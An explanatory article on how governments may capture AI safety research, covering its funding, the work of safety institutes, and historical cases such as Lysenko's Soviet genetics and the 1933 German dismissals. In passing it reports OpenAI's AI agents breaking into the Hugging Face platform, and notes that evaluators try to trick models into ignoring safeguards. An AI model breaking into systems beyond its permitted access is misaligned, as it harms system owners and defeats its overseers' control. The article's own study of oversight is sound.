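# Political capture of AI safety research when governments change

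## What political capture means and who pays for AI safety research

Governments pay for much of the world's scientific research, and they use that position in very different ways. In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator being built in Texas, after its estimated cost passed $10 billion. Many physicists lost their jobs, but Congress took no position on which particles exist, and physicists kept reporting what they found at other machines. In the Soviet Union, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko wrote a report rejecting the genetics that biologists taught elsewhere. In August 1948 he told a session of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the report, so any Soviet biologist who published ordinary results on genes after that was contradicting the party.

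Political capture occurs when a government uses its power over research to make the findings, the questions or the staff serve its political aims instead of the evidence. The plainest form is telling a field what it can conclude, as the Central Committee did, whereas Congress reduced its spending on a field.

AI safety research aims to measure and reduce the harm that AI systems could do. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and methods for making systems behave as intended. Governments took it up late, with Britain founding a state body for such tests in 2023 and the United States setting one up at about the same time. Both have since renamed their institutes. How exposed the field is to capture depends on what counts as capture and who pays for the work.

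### Capture, priorities, industry and secrecy

Most government influence on research is priority setting, an elected government's ordinary choice of which research to fund. A government may openly prefer batteries to astronomy, as long as the astronomers still working can report what they observe. Private funders can also choose a topic without controlling the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* describes such a grant, in which OpenAI chose the subject but the research teams keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative or inconclusive findings.

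Political capture, in which a government puts pressure on researchers, differs from what economists call "regulatory capture", in which companies come to steer the agency that supervises them by lobbying it, hiring its staff or supplying the expertise it lacks. The two can occur together. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute the US institute's findings in deference to the technology industry. If that happened, the government would be interfering with the research and the companies would benefit.

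Secrecy is harder to classify, because some findings are dangerous to publish. A tester who discovers that a model gives a workable recipe for a nerve agent should not publish the recipe, and withholding it is not capture. Secrecy with a real security reason usually covers only the dangerous details and leaves the general finding public. It also applies whether the finding makes the government look good or bad, and someone outside the chain of command, such as a legislative committee, can review the material. When a government cites security but lets no one outside review the material, outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding something dangerous or suppressing an unwelcome finding.

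Three questions help to sort the cases:

- Did the act change what researchers may find or say, or who may work on the subject?
- Was the government's stated reason one that evidence could settle?
- Did the government treat equal cases equally?

Evidence can settle whether one programme duplicates another or whether a laboratory's results replicate, but not whether a science is "bourgeois" or a field is hostile to the nation. A government may still use a checkable reason as a pretext, so it matters whether it looked at the evidence and what it did when the evidence contradicted its reason. Capture is most likely when a government restricts findings or staff, gives a reason that no evidence could disprove, and singles out one field while leaving comparable fields alone.

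The answers will sometimes conflict. Cancelling the collider did not restrict what physicists could find or say, and anyone could check the cost estimates. It is less clear that the collider received equal treatment, because the House of Representatives saved the space station by a single vote that same year, even though the station's costs had also grown. Unequal treatment alone is weak evidence of capture, since every budget favours something. It is stronger evidence when the only visible difference between the field that lost its money and the field that kept it is that the first had embarrassed the government.

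A government that wants to influence a research field can defund, relabel or redirect it. Defunding means ending or withholding the field's money, whether by law, through the budget or by cancelling grants already awarded, as when an agency stops a five-year study in its third year. Relabeling changes the official name or vocabulary, whether or not the work changes, as when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Redirection keeps the money and staff but assigns them to questions the government prefers, as when a ministry keeps a climate laboratory open but has its scientists survey minerals.

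Two further terms describe what happens to the field itself. Politicization occurs when people come to see a research field as belonging to one party or camp, so that a candidate can win applause by attacking a subject that both parties once funded. A chilling effect occurs when researchers avoid work or words that are still permitted, for fear of losing money, jobs or safety. For example, an applicant might delete a legal word from a proposal because a colleague lost a grant over it. Chilling effects are the hardest of these to measure, since the lost work leaves no record.

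A serious objection to drawing any of these lines is that publicly funded research has always been political, and "capture" is only what researchers call priority setting when it goes against them. Ministers decided that there should be a space programme and a war on cancer, and scientists largely study the questions that people in power want answered. Arm's-length funding, in which expert panels make the choice, does not remove politics either, because the experts are unelected and have careers, friends and convictions of their own.

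The objection is right that a government can choose which research questions to fund, but wrong to extend this to the answers. A government can decide whether to pay for a study of a pesticide without deciding whether the pesticide is harmful. If it decides the answer too, it has wasted its money, even by its own standards. The objection still has some force when a government chooses questions so narrowly that no unwelcome answer can come up. No definition will settle those cases. Judging them depends mostly on comparison with similar fields, along with what officials said at the time about why they acted.

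### Who pays

AI companies, philanthropic funders, government institutes, and universities on public grants pay for AI safety research. The companies probably spend the most, but their spending is the hardest to establish.

The most direct figure comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in September 2026, partly to show outsiders how it divides its computing power, or compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took an estimated 6 percent or so of the compute that went into AI research and development from July 13 to 20. The estimate covers only one company and one week. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), relays Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less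 compute than training a leading model, so the share does not measure the company's whole safety effort.

Still, 6 percent is a lot of money given how much Anthropic spends on compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Part of that spending pays for serving customers, and the 6 percent does not apply to that part. If between half and three quarters went to research and development, the safety share would be between $300 million and $450 million for the quarter. The split is an assumption, so this range gives only the order of magnitude.

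Whether 6 percent is high or low depends on what it is compared with. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that gives 5 percent of all its compute to safety, 50 percent to making models more capable and 45 percent to customers. Gan also cites two much larger figures: OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20 percent of the compute it had then secured, over four years, on the problem of controlling superhuman AI, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages have different denominators, so none can be compared directly with Anthropic's. A more basic problem, which Gan also notes, is that outsiders can detect and count compute but would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and genuine safety work can make a model more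 capable.

Headcounts have the same problem. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated safety staffing at the leading developers and likened it to a rounding error. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent, and criticizes it for leaving "safety" undefined. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 full-time technical researchers across the field in 2025, including company teams. The two counts almost certainly cover different kinds of work, so comparing them gives only a guess that about three fifths of the field works at those four companies.

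Publications are no better a guide to how much of their research effort AI companies put into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and found that the safety share was falling at Anthropic and rising somewhat at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that the count missed many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate site, and that the companies publish little of the work that makes their main models stronger.

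Companies also fund some subjects more than others. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate research concentrates on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and aligning it with its developer's intentions, and gives less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

Philanthropy is the next largest source. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its publicly listed grants for AI safety total about $400 million for 2025, and rough forecasts for 2026 are near $1 billion. Much of this money comes from donors in the effective altruism movement, whose spending on AI safety in 2019 was estimated at about $40 million. All these totals are uncertain because some grants are never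 made public and the same money can be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

This money keeps whole organisations going. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood is one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, announced a broader base of funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), with Coefficient Giving again among them.

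Far larger sums may come from the AI companies' own shares. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a range of causes, including technical work on resilience to AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Neither promise is specific to safety research. The value of such gifts depends on the share price, which is why Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how safety funders would fare if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value.

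Governments pay much less. The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The UK institute also passes some money on to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and at most £4 million in total, for projects that protect societal systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* compares countries' research capacity partly by whether they have a national safety research body and dedicated public funding, but a country can meet both criteria while its ministers decide what the body publishes.

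There is no good figure for AI safety funding at universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* cites $1.5 billion in US federal money for non-defence academic research on AI and notes that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. But the federal figure covers all AI research, and safety is presumably a small part of it.

These figures measure different things over different periods, so they cannot be summed, but their ranking is fairly clear. On the arithmetic above, Anthropic's safety compute for one quarter cost at least thirty times what the US institute receives in a year. A government that tried to defund the field by cutting its own spending would therefore remove only a small share of the money. That share matters more than its size suggests, because it includes funding for the testing bodies that report to the state.

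### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI models and runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers may gauge biological risk by asking the model questions a weapon builder would need answered, having specialists grade the replies, and comparing the results with what people manage without the model. They may gauge cyber risk by giving the model a simulated network and seeing how far it can break in without help. They also try to persuade or trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. The results go to the company, which can fix faults before release, and to the rest of government. The public learns the results if the institute publishes them.

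Government testing of AI models depends on access to them. ABC News compares AI safety with car safety, where the US road safety agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. A crash tester can buy the car, but nobody can buy a model that its developer has not yet released. Even a released model usually runs on the company's own servers, behind safeguards that a tester may need the company to switch off. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) observes that large technology companies have little incentive to open their platforms to potential competitors. A government tester does not compete with them, but it can publish damaging results, which also gives them a reason to refuse access.

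In the United States, access to AI companies' models has depended on the companies' promises. Under President Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. They had also made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to advance AI safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited a company with keeping that commitment if it produced research, or built research tools, for safeguards and safety evaluations. This standard is modest, since a company could meet it without giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. In September 2026, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

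Companies have reasons to cooperate with a government institute. It can find a fault before customers do, and its specialists know things about weapons that a software company does not. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. But the institute needs the goodwill of both companies and ministers, because a company that dislikes a finding can decline the next test, and a minister who dislikes one can replace the director. Anthropic plans a different arrangement, in which evaluators from several independent organisations would work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would remove the dependence on a minister, but the evaluators would still need the company's consent.

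## Soviet genetics under Lysenko, and the physics that was spared

The state was the only employer of Soviet biologists, and in the 1920s it treated them well. It expected geneticists to supply better crops. Nikolai Vavilov, the best known of them, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds of food plants and their wild relatives, and he built a network of breeding stations to use them. In January 1929 more than 2,000 people attended a national congress of geneticists and breeders, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. That same year Vavilov became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. In 1948 the party used a session of the same academy to outlaw genetics.

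### Hunger and the promise of quick yields

At the end of the 1920s Stalin began forcing peasants into collective farms, and officials seized their grain. Harvests failed, and the famine of 1932 and 1933 killed about six million people, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). Officials wanted higher yields at once. Geneticists said they could breed a new crop variety in four or five years, but Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. He also came from a Ukrainian peasant family, and the party wanted workers and peasants to replace the old educated class.

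Lysenko made his name with a technique called vernalization. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn, and a hard winter can kill it. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seed, then sowed it in spring. Experimenters in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect without seeing it raise yields. In November 1929 several leading Soviet crop scientists called the method promising and advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. The authorities ordered farms to adopt it anyway in 1931. By 1935 it had proved far too laborious, and it could also reduce the number of seeds that sprouted, but Lysenko blamed enemies for the failures.

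### What Lysenko held, and why genetics contradicted it

Lysenko claimed that the cold changed the wheat's heredity and that later generations would keep the new habit without further treatment. He and his ally Isai Prezent, a Marxist ideologist, denied that genes existed. They held that a breeder could "retrain" a plant by changing its growing conditions, and that its offspring would inherit the result. Lysenko named the doctrine after Ivan Michurin, a famous fruit breeder who had just died and whose methods had little to do with it.

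According to genetics, a plant passes on its genes, and chilling a seed affects how that plant grows without turning its genes into those of a spring variety. Genes do change by mutation, but not because the plant needs them to. Useful mutations become common because the plants that carry them leave more seed, or because a breeder selects those plants.

A simple trial can test the two theories against each other. A breeder chills winter wheat, grows it, collects its seed and sows that seed the next spring without chilling it. The new plants should ripen that summer if Lysenko was right, but stay leafy, as winter wheat normally does when sown in spring, if the geneticists were right. The trial needs many plants and a careful count, because a few stray spring wheat seeds in the batch could make it appear to support Lysenko. Lysenko rejected statistics altogether. His claims to have turned winter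 wheat into spring wheat had no scientific merit, as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* notes, but they appealed to leaders desperate for food.

Soviet leaders had plausible reasons to support Lysenko. People were starving, so it was fair to expect practical results from farm research, and many geneticists worked on fruit flies. Some biologists abroad still believed that organisms could inherit acquired traits. Lysenko also told Stalin that Western genetics served eugenics and racism, and a number of Western geneticists had indeed promoted eugenics. But Lysenko's main claim was about wheat, and the government did not wait for field trials that could have settled it. Stalin, who had begun his terror, also liked the explanation that enemies were to blame.

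### The arrest and death of Vavilov

Vavilov at first helped Lysenko, as the commissar for agriculture had told him to, and Borinskaya and colleagues believe he did so in good faith. In 1935 the government removed Vavilov as president of the agricultural academy. Stalin's police shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians between 1936 and 1938, including Vavilov's successor as president, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. The purge killed people in every profession, so not all of these academicians were shot over genetics. Nobody has an exact count of the geneticists and agronomists among the purge's victims.

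In June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements and spreading the idea that the state persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. At the plant institute he had led, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, twelve more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Lysenko took over Vavilov's other institute, which worked on genetics. Even then, schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticizing Lysenko in public.

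### The August session

After the Second World War the geneticists regained some influence. In December 1945 leaders of the Academy of Sciences, which was separate from the agricultural academy and more prestigious, opposed Lysenko's election to their governing board. Then another famine killed about two million people. Lysenko was growing a "branching" wheat, with extra side ears on each head, from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had personally given him. He promised it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, at a time when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800, although he knew that earlier attempts to farm it had failed.

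In October 1947 Lysenko asked Stalin for protection from his critics. Stalin answered four days later that Michurin's was the only scientific theory in biology and that "The future belongs to Michurin." He did not announce this, and the party's propaganda department continued to let biologists hold meetings against Lysenko. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the head of the department's science section, gave a lecture that partly took their side. Lysenko listened to it in secret, complained to Stalin and offered to resign. Stalin backed him. On 15 July the Politburo, the party's top committee, agreed to appoint supporters of Lysenko to the agricultural academy and to let him present a report to it.

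About 700 people attended the session, which ran from 31 July to 7 August. The organizers prepared it so quickly and quietly that most of Lysenko's opponents outside the academy did not know about it. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport heard of it by chance and had trouble getting into the building. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics. When Lysenko announced the Central Committee's approval on the last day, three of the eight recanted immediately. The others recanted later, except Rapoport, whom the party expelled.

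Historians disagree about how open the contest was. Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was certain to win, because the Cold War made anyone with friends in the West suspect and because Stalin needed someone to blame for the famine. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, argues that the result depended on how the participants acted. The party had invited scholars to copy its ritual of "criticism and self-criticism", in which subordinates attacked a boss while a higher official judged the dispute. Lysenko nearly lost at first, but recovered by presenting himself as the underdog and appealing to an even higher official. Stalin's letter of October 1947 supports Borinskaya and colleagues. Yet Zhdanov would hardly have given his lecture if he had known of that letter, so even well-placed officials seem to have thought the question was open.

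Stalin also edited Lysenko's report before the session. The historian Kirill Rossianov studied the corrections, and *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes them. Lysenko had divided science by class into Soviet and "bourgeois" kinds. Stalin replaced "bourgeois" with "idealistic" (the Marxist term of abuse for theories that put ideas before matter) or "reactionary", and "Soviet" biology with "scientific" biology. Gerovitch reads this as a move from the class language of the 1930s to the language of the Cold War. The edits also presented Lysenko's theory as true for everyone, which made it a claim that experiments could refute, at the same time as the party forbade Soviet biologists to do so.

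### How many people lost their posts

On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists". Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, including 66 professors. Kojevnikov, who worked from party archives, found that the party's Secretariat replaced a dozen directors of institutes and departments, and that the ministry removed over a hundred professors. The two counts of professors differ, but the overall scale is similar. Strunnikov put the total who lost their jobs, their rank or a leading position at several thousand, which is only an order of magnitude and includes demotions as well as dismissals.

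Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, and laboratories lost their mutant strains, which can take years to breed again. At least three biologists killed themselves. Moscow State University dismissed the entire staff of its departments of genetics and Darwinism, and Prezent's followers moved into their offices.

The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people. Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai's brother. He publicly praised Lysenko's doctrine, and in return the Academy kept control of its own purge. He wrote in his diary that "Everything is so sad and shameful". The party also turned down some proposals. For example, the Secretariat rejected the ministry's proposal to remove a number of biology books from public libraries.

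Almost all the other socialist countries made their schools and universities teach Lysenko's biology, and Bulgaria and China persecuted geneticists. East Germany was just as dependent on Moscow but largely did not adopt the doctrine.

### The physics conference that never met

After August 1948 institutes across the country held meetings about the session, and each field had to find its own "idealists" and "cosmopolitans", as a passage that Pechenkin quotes describes. "Cosmopolitan" meant someone too friendly to the West, and most of the people the party accused of it were Jews. Physics offered obvious targets. Relativity and quantum mechanics came from the West, and critics said that quantum mechanics set limits on what anyone could know about nature, which Marxist philosophy rejected. (The "German physics" movement had attacked the same theories on racial grounds.)

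In November 1948 Kaftanov's ministry drafted a proposal for a national conference on idealism in physics, which Kojevnikov (1996) traces through the archives in *President of Stalin's Academy*. Sergei Vavilov co-signed the proposal and added a clause giving the Academy a part in the conference, apparently because Lysenko had won by settling matters before the Academy could react. A committee then met 41 times in three months. Its most active members were physicists from Moscow University, who resented the Academy's control of journals, money and honours. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, also finds material and personal rivalries behind the philosophical dispute, and traces some of them to the war years.

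By mid-March 1949 the committee had approved nearly all the speeches, printed invitations for 600 people and drafted a resolution that accused Lev Landau and Abram Joffe of grovelling to the West, Pyotr Kapitza of cosmopolitanism, and Yakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov of spreading the idealistic side of physical theories. The conference was due to open on 21 March but did not.

The best-known explanation for why physics was spared is the atomic bomb. Physicists said, and David Holloway accepts in his history of the Soviet bomb, that the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, warned his political chief, Lavrenty Beria, that the conference would damage the work. In this account, Beria took the matter to Stalin. *Stalin and the Bomb* (The American Spectator, 1995) repeats Holloway's version, in which Stalin called the conference off with the words "Leave them in peace". Pollock uses the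 rest of the remark, "We can always shoot them later", as a chapter title in *Stalin and the Soviet science wars*.

Kojevnikov doubts this story. No document supports it, and an official could not safely suggest, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov also had little standing before the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949. Party records show that on 9 April the Secretariat considered Kaftanov's request to reschedule the conference for May. Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the propaganda department, advised postponing it because the organizers had not prepared it properly, without naming a new date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much thought, and the conference never took place. Kojevnikov suspects a quiet intrigue, possibly with Sergei Vavilov's help.

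The missing document is weak evidence against Holloway, because Stalin could have settled the matter by telephone and the Secretariat would still have recorded a postponement. The evidence for the conversation is also weak, since it rests on what physicists told one another. According to a review in the socialist journal ISJ, Pollock found no explicit reason for the cancellation in the records, though the reviewer thinks the bomb was plainly the reason. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, also credits the bomb with saving physics from the fate of biology, but shows that physicists had already fought off such attacks in the 1930s, before the country had a bomb project. The bomb probably made officials reluctant to disturb physics, whatever Kurchatov did or did not say to Beria.

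Physics was also in less danger than genetics had been. The draft resolution would have humiliated several leading physicists and moved jobs and money to the universities, but it would not have banned a theory. The critics had no one like Lysenko, who promised practical results and had Stalin's personal backing.

Access to Stalin could save a discipline that had no military value, as linguistics showed a year later. Soviet linguists were then close to making the theories of Nikolai Marr compulsory. Marr had taught that language belongs to social classes and that the world's languages began separately and are merging into one. In April 1950 Georgian party leaders introduced Stalin to Arnold Chikobava, one of the few linguists who still opposed Marr openly. Stalin commissioned an article from him for the party newspaper, *Pravda*, and some weeks later published his own, which rejected Marr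 and restored the conventional approach that Western linguists used. Stalin wrote there that no science can flourish "without a battle of opinions, without freedom of criticism", although Soviet geneticists were still out of work.

### Shelter under other names

Some geneticists kept working by relabeling their research. Pavel Lukyanenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the August session he credited the result to Michurin's biology. Relabeling let some practical breeding continue, but nobody could teach genetics openly that way.

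The bomb project also protected a few geneticists, because the state needed to know how radiation affects living things. Holloway calls the closed defence laboratories "islands of intellectual autonomy". Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky, a geneticist whom Soviet police had arrested in Berlin in 1945, studied radiation and heredity at one of them, in the Urals, while the ban on genetics was at its strictest.

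Physics institutes sheltered geneticists mostly after Stalin's death in 1953. Borinskaya and colleagues record that the Academy of Sciences began to set up genetics laboratories inside these institutes in 1956 and 1957. Nikolai Dubinin, whom Lysenko had attacked by name in 1948, opened a laboratory of "radiation genetics" at the Institute of Biophysics. Rapoport returned to research at the Institute of Chemical Physics, whose director, Nikolai Semenov, had just won a Nobel Prize. Kurchatov's atomic energy institute added a department of radiobiology. The directors of these institutes had money and the state's trust, and Lysenko had no authority over them. But they could take in only a few people, and by then most of the biologists who had lost their posts in 1948 had spent eight years or more outside their field.

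### Cybernetics, from pseudoscience to official favour

Cybernetics, named by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1948, is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It treated the brain and the computer as comparable devices. In the early 1950s Soviet journalists, philosophers and psychologists attacked it as part of the campaign against Western ideas. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* lists some of their inconsistent charges: cybernetics was both "idealistic" and "mechanistic", and both a pseudoscience and a dangerous weapon.

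Meanwhile the government was paying for computers. In January 1950 it secretly ordered two large digital machines, and in December 1951 engineers in Kiev finished a smaller one, the first stored-program computer to run in continental Europe. Designers of nuclear weapons and missiles used these machines as soon as they worked. Gerovitch shows how computer specialists dealt with the contradiction by presenting the computer as a neutral tool for arithmetic and leaving comparisons of machines with brains and societies to the critics. The critics accepted this distinction and praised the computer as a real technical achievement. To maintain it, Soviet specialists had to confine computing to mathematical physics for some years and give up modelling living things or societies.

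The attacks on cybernetics eased after Stalin died. According to Burda's *How cybernetics ceased to be a pseudoscience*, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov and Anatoly Kitov, who headed the Defence Ministry's computing centre, held seminars on the subject and used its name openly, and nobody stopped them. By the early 1960s officials were hailing it as "science in the service of communism". Gerovitch writes in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that members of the movement hoped the exact language of computing would free other sciences from ideology. Cybernetics also gave geneticists another shelter, since Lyapunov's journal, *Problems of Cybernetics*, printed their papers. By the end of the 1960s, in Gerovitch's account, official favour had turned cybernetics into a shallow fashion.

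### Lysenko's fall and the slow recovery

Lysenko had begun to lose support even under Stalin, who received reports that Lysenko's methods were failing. In 1951 the authorities stripped Prezent of his posts and the party expelled him, and in 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticize Lysenko's ideas about species. After Stalin died, Lysenko won over the next leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields.

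In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Three biologists wrote it, but the signatures hardest to ignore came from physicists and mathematicians, including Landau, Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser on farming, and criticizing him was still unsafe. Leningrad University resumed genetics lectures that year, and the first new Soviet genetics textbook came out in 1963.

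In October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev from power, for reasons that had little to do with biology, and Lysenko lost his protector. In 1965 the Academy of Sciences took the Institute of Genetics away from him and sent a commission to examine his experimental farm. The commission published a damning report, 36 years after the crop scientists had asked for tests.

Genetics returned to the curriculum, but Lysenko's followers kept their chairs and trained new students. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. An unspoken ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and the authorities prosecuted or drove abroad some of the people who investigated the August session. In 2014 one of Lysenko's former students published a book, partly funded by Russia's Ministry of Culture, that praised Lysenko as a patriot and called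 geneticists national traitors.

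## The German dismissals of 1933 and where the scientists went

The Nazi government dismissed scientists mainly for their ancestry and did not interfere with most of their theories. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, German universities were among the best in the world in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Their professors were civil servants, so the government could remove them by changing the rules of public employment.

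### The civil service law

The cabinet rewrote those rules on 7 April 1933. The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933), as reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, let ministers remove officials "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law". Section 3 required officials of "non-Aryan descent" to retire, and an ordinance a few days later applied this to anyone with even one Jewish grandparent. Section 4 let ministers dismiss people whose political past raised doubts about their loyalty. Nobody could appeal, and people removed under either section after less than ten years' service got no pension.

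The government said it was restoring a professional civil service. On the most favourable reading, the republic founded in November 1918 had given posts to unqualified political allies, and any state may expect competent and loyal officials. Section 2 did cover officials who had joined since 1918 without the usual training. But a research record, which could answer a charge of incompetence, was no defence for a professor dismissed for having a Jewish grandparent.

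The law exempted "non-Aryan" officials who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the First World War. These exemptions ended in 1935. A further order of 6 May 1933 confirmed that the law covered university professors, even retired ones. According to Tschentscher's translation of the *Third Ordinance to Implement the Law for the Re-Establishment of Lifelong Civil Service*, everyone removed also lost the licence to teach, including private lecturers, the junior scholars who taught while waiting for a chair.

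In the sample used in *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), about one in seven physicists and chemists lost their posts, as did nearly one in five mathematicians. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports a higher share for chemistry, based on a different sample. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93, or 17.4 percent, were dismissed between 1933 and 1941. Of those 93, 87 percent were Jewish, and most of the others had a Jewish spouse. Austria's universities came under the same policy after Germany annexed the country in 1938.

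Protest by individual scientists had little effect. James Franck, a Nobel laureate whose war service exempted him from dismissal, resigned publicly, while his Göttingen colleague Max Born left quietly. The chemist Fritz Haber, who had led Germany's chemical weapons work in the First World War, resigned after the government ordered him to dismiss most of his institute's staff. The army then installed its own director because it wanted the institute for chemical weapons research. Walker concludes in *The German Physical Society under National Socialism in Context* that none of these responses worked, because competent colleagues were always ready to take the empty posts. Max Planck and Werner Heisenberg tried to rebuild physics by finding good candidates whom the regime would accept as "Aryan", which made them appear to endorse the racial rule.

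### "German physics" and the attack on Heisenberg

Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, wanted the state to reject theories as well as people. Scientific American's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"* recounts their argument that racial traits show in scientific thinking. Stark claimed in *Nature* in 1938 that "Nordic" physicists mostly start from experiments and Jewish physicists from abstract theory. Some of this complaint was common among older experimenters, who distrusted relativity and quantum mechanics for being so mathematical. But experiments could test both theories, and the ancestry of the people who proposed them had no bearing on the results.

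Stark had supported Hitler when few prominent scientists did, and the new government rewarded him. He became president of the Reich Physical-Technical Institute, the national standards laboratory, and of the German Research Foundation, the main source of research grants. He also wanted to control university appointments, the physics journals and the German Physical Society. At the society's meeting in September 1933, he announced that his institute would direct physics across the country. Max von Laue, a friend of Einstein, had already given a talk there that compared the campaign against relativity to the Church's persecution of Galileo. The society chose an industrial physicist as its president instead of Stark. Hoffmann and Walker (2004) note in *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* that nobody disciplined Laue.

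Stark's best-known attack came in July 1937, when Arnold Sommerfeld was due to retire from his chair of theoretical physics in Munich and Heisenberg was the obvious successor. The attack appeared in the weekly newspaper of the SS, the Nazi party's police and security force, and called Heisenberg a "White Jew", meaning a non-Jew who thought like a Jew. Heisenberg appealed to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler, and Himmler's staff investigated him for about a year. Valiunas (2019), in *The Most Dangerous Possible German*, finds it troubling that Heisenberg, who could have emigrated, cared so much about having the regime clear his "honor".

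The aeronautical engineer Ludwig Prandtl wrote to Himmler in Heisenberg's defence in July 1938. Prandtl conceded that some Jewish researchers had been inferior, and called Einstein insufferable as a person. But he insisted that Einstein was a first-class physicist, and that leaving out his laws would destroy the physics built on them. Himmler ended the attacks on Heisenberg that month. *The rise of Nazism to the beginning of the war* quotes him as writing that Germany could not afford to lose or kill Heisenberg, because he was still fairly young. Even so, the Munich chair went to Wilhelm Müller, an opponent of modern theoretical physics.

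That appointment was one of the movement's few successes. Stark quarrelled with so many officials that he had to give up the research foundation in 1936 and the standards institute in 1939. Walker argues that the Nazi leaders never planned to change the content of science, and that most of them did not think science important enough to bother with. Officials under Hitler competed for authority, so physicists whom Stark threatened were able to find patrons in the armed forces and the arms industry, which cared more about useful results than about ideology. Physicists went on publishing on relativity and citing Einstein, and the state never made Stark's views compulsory as the Soviet party later did with Lysenko's.

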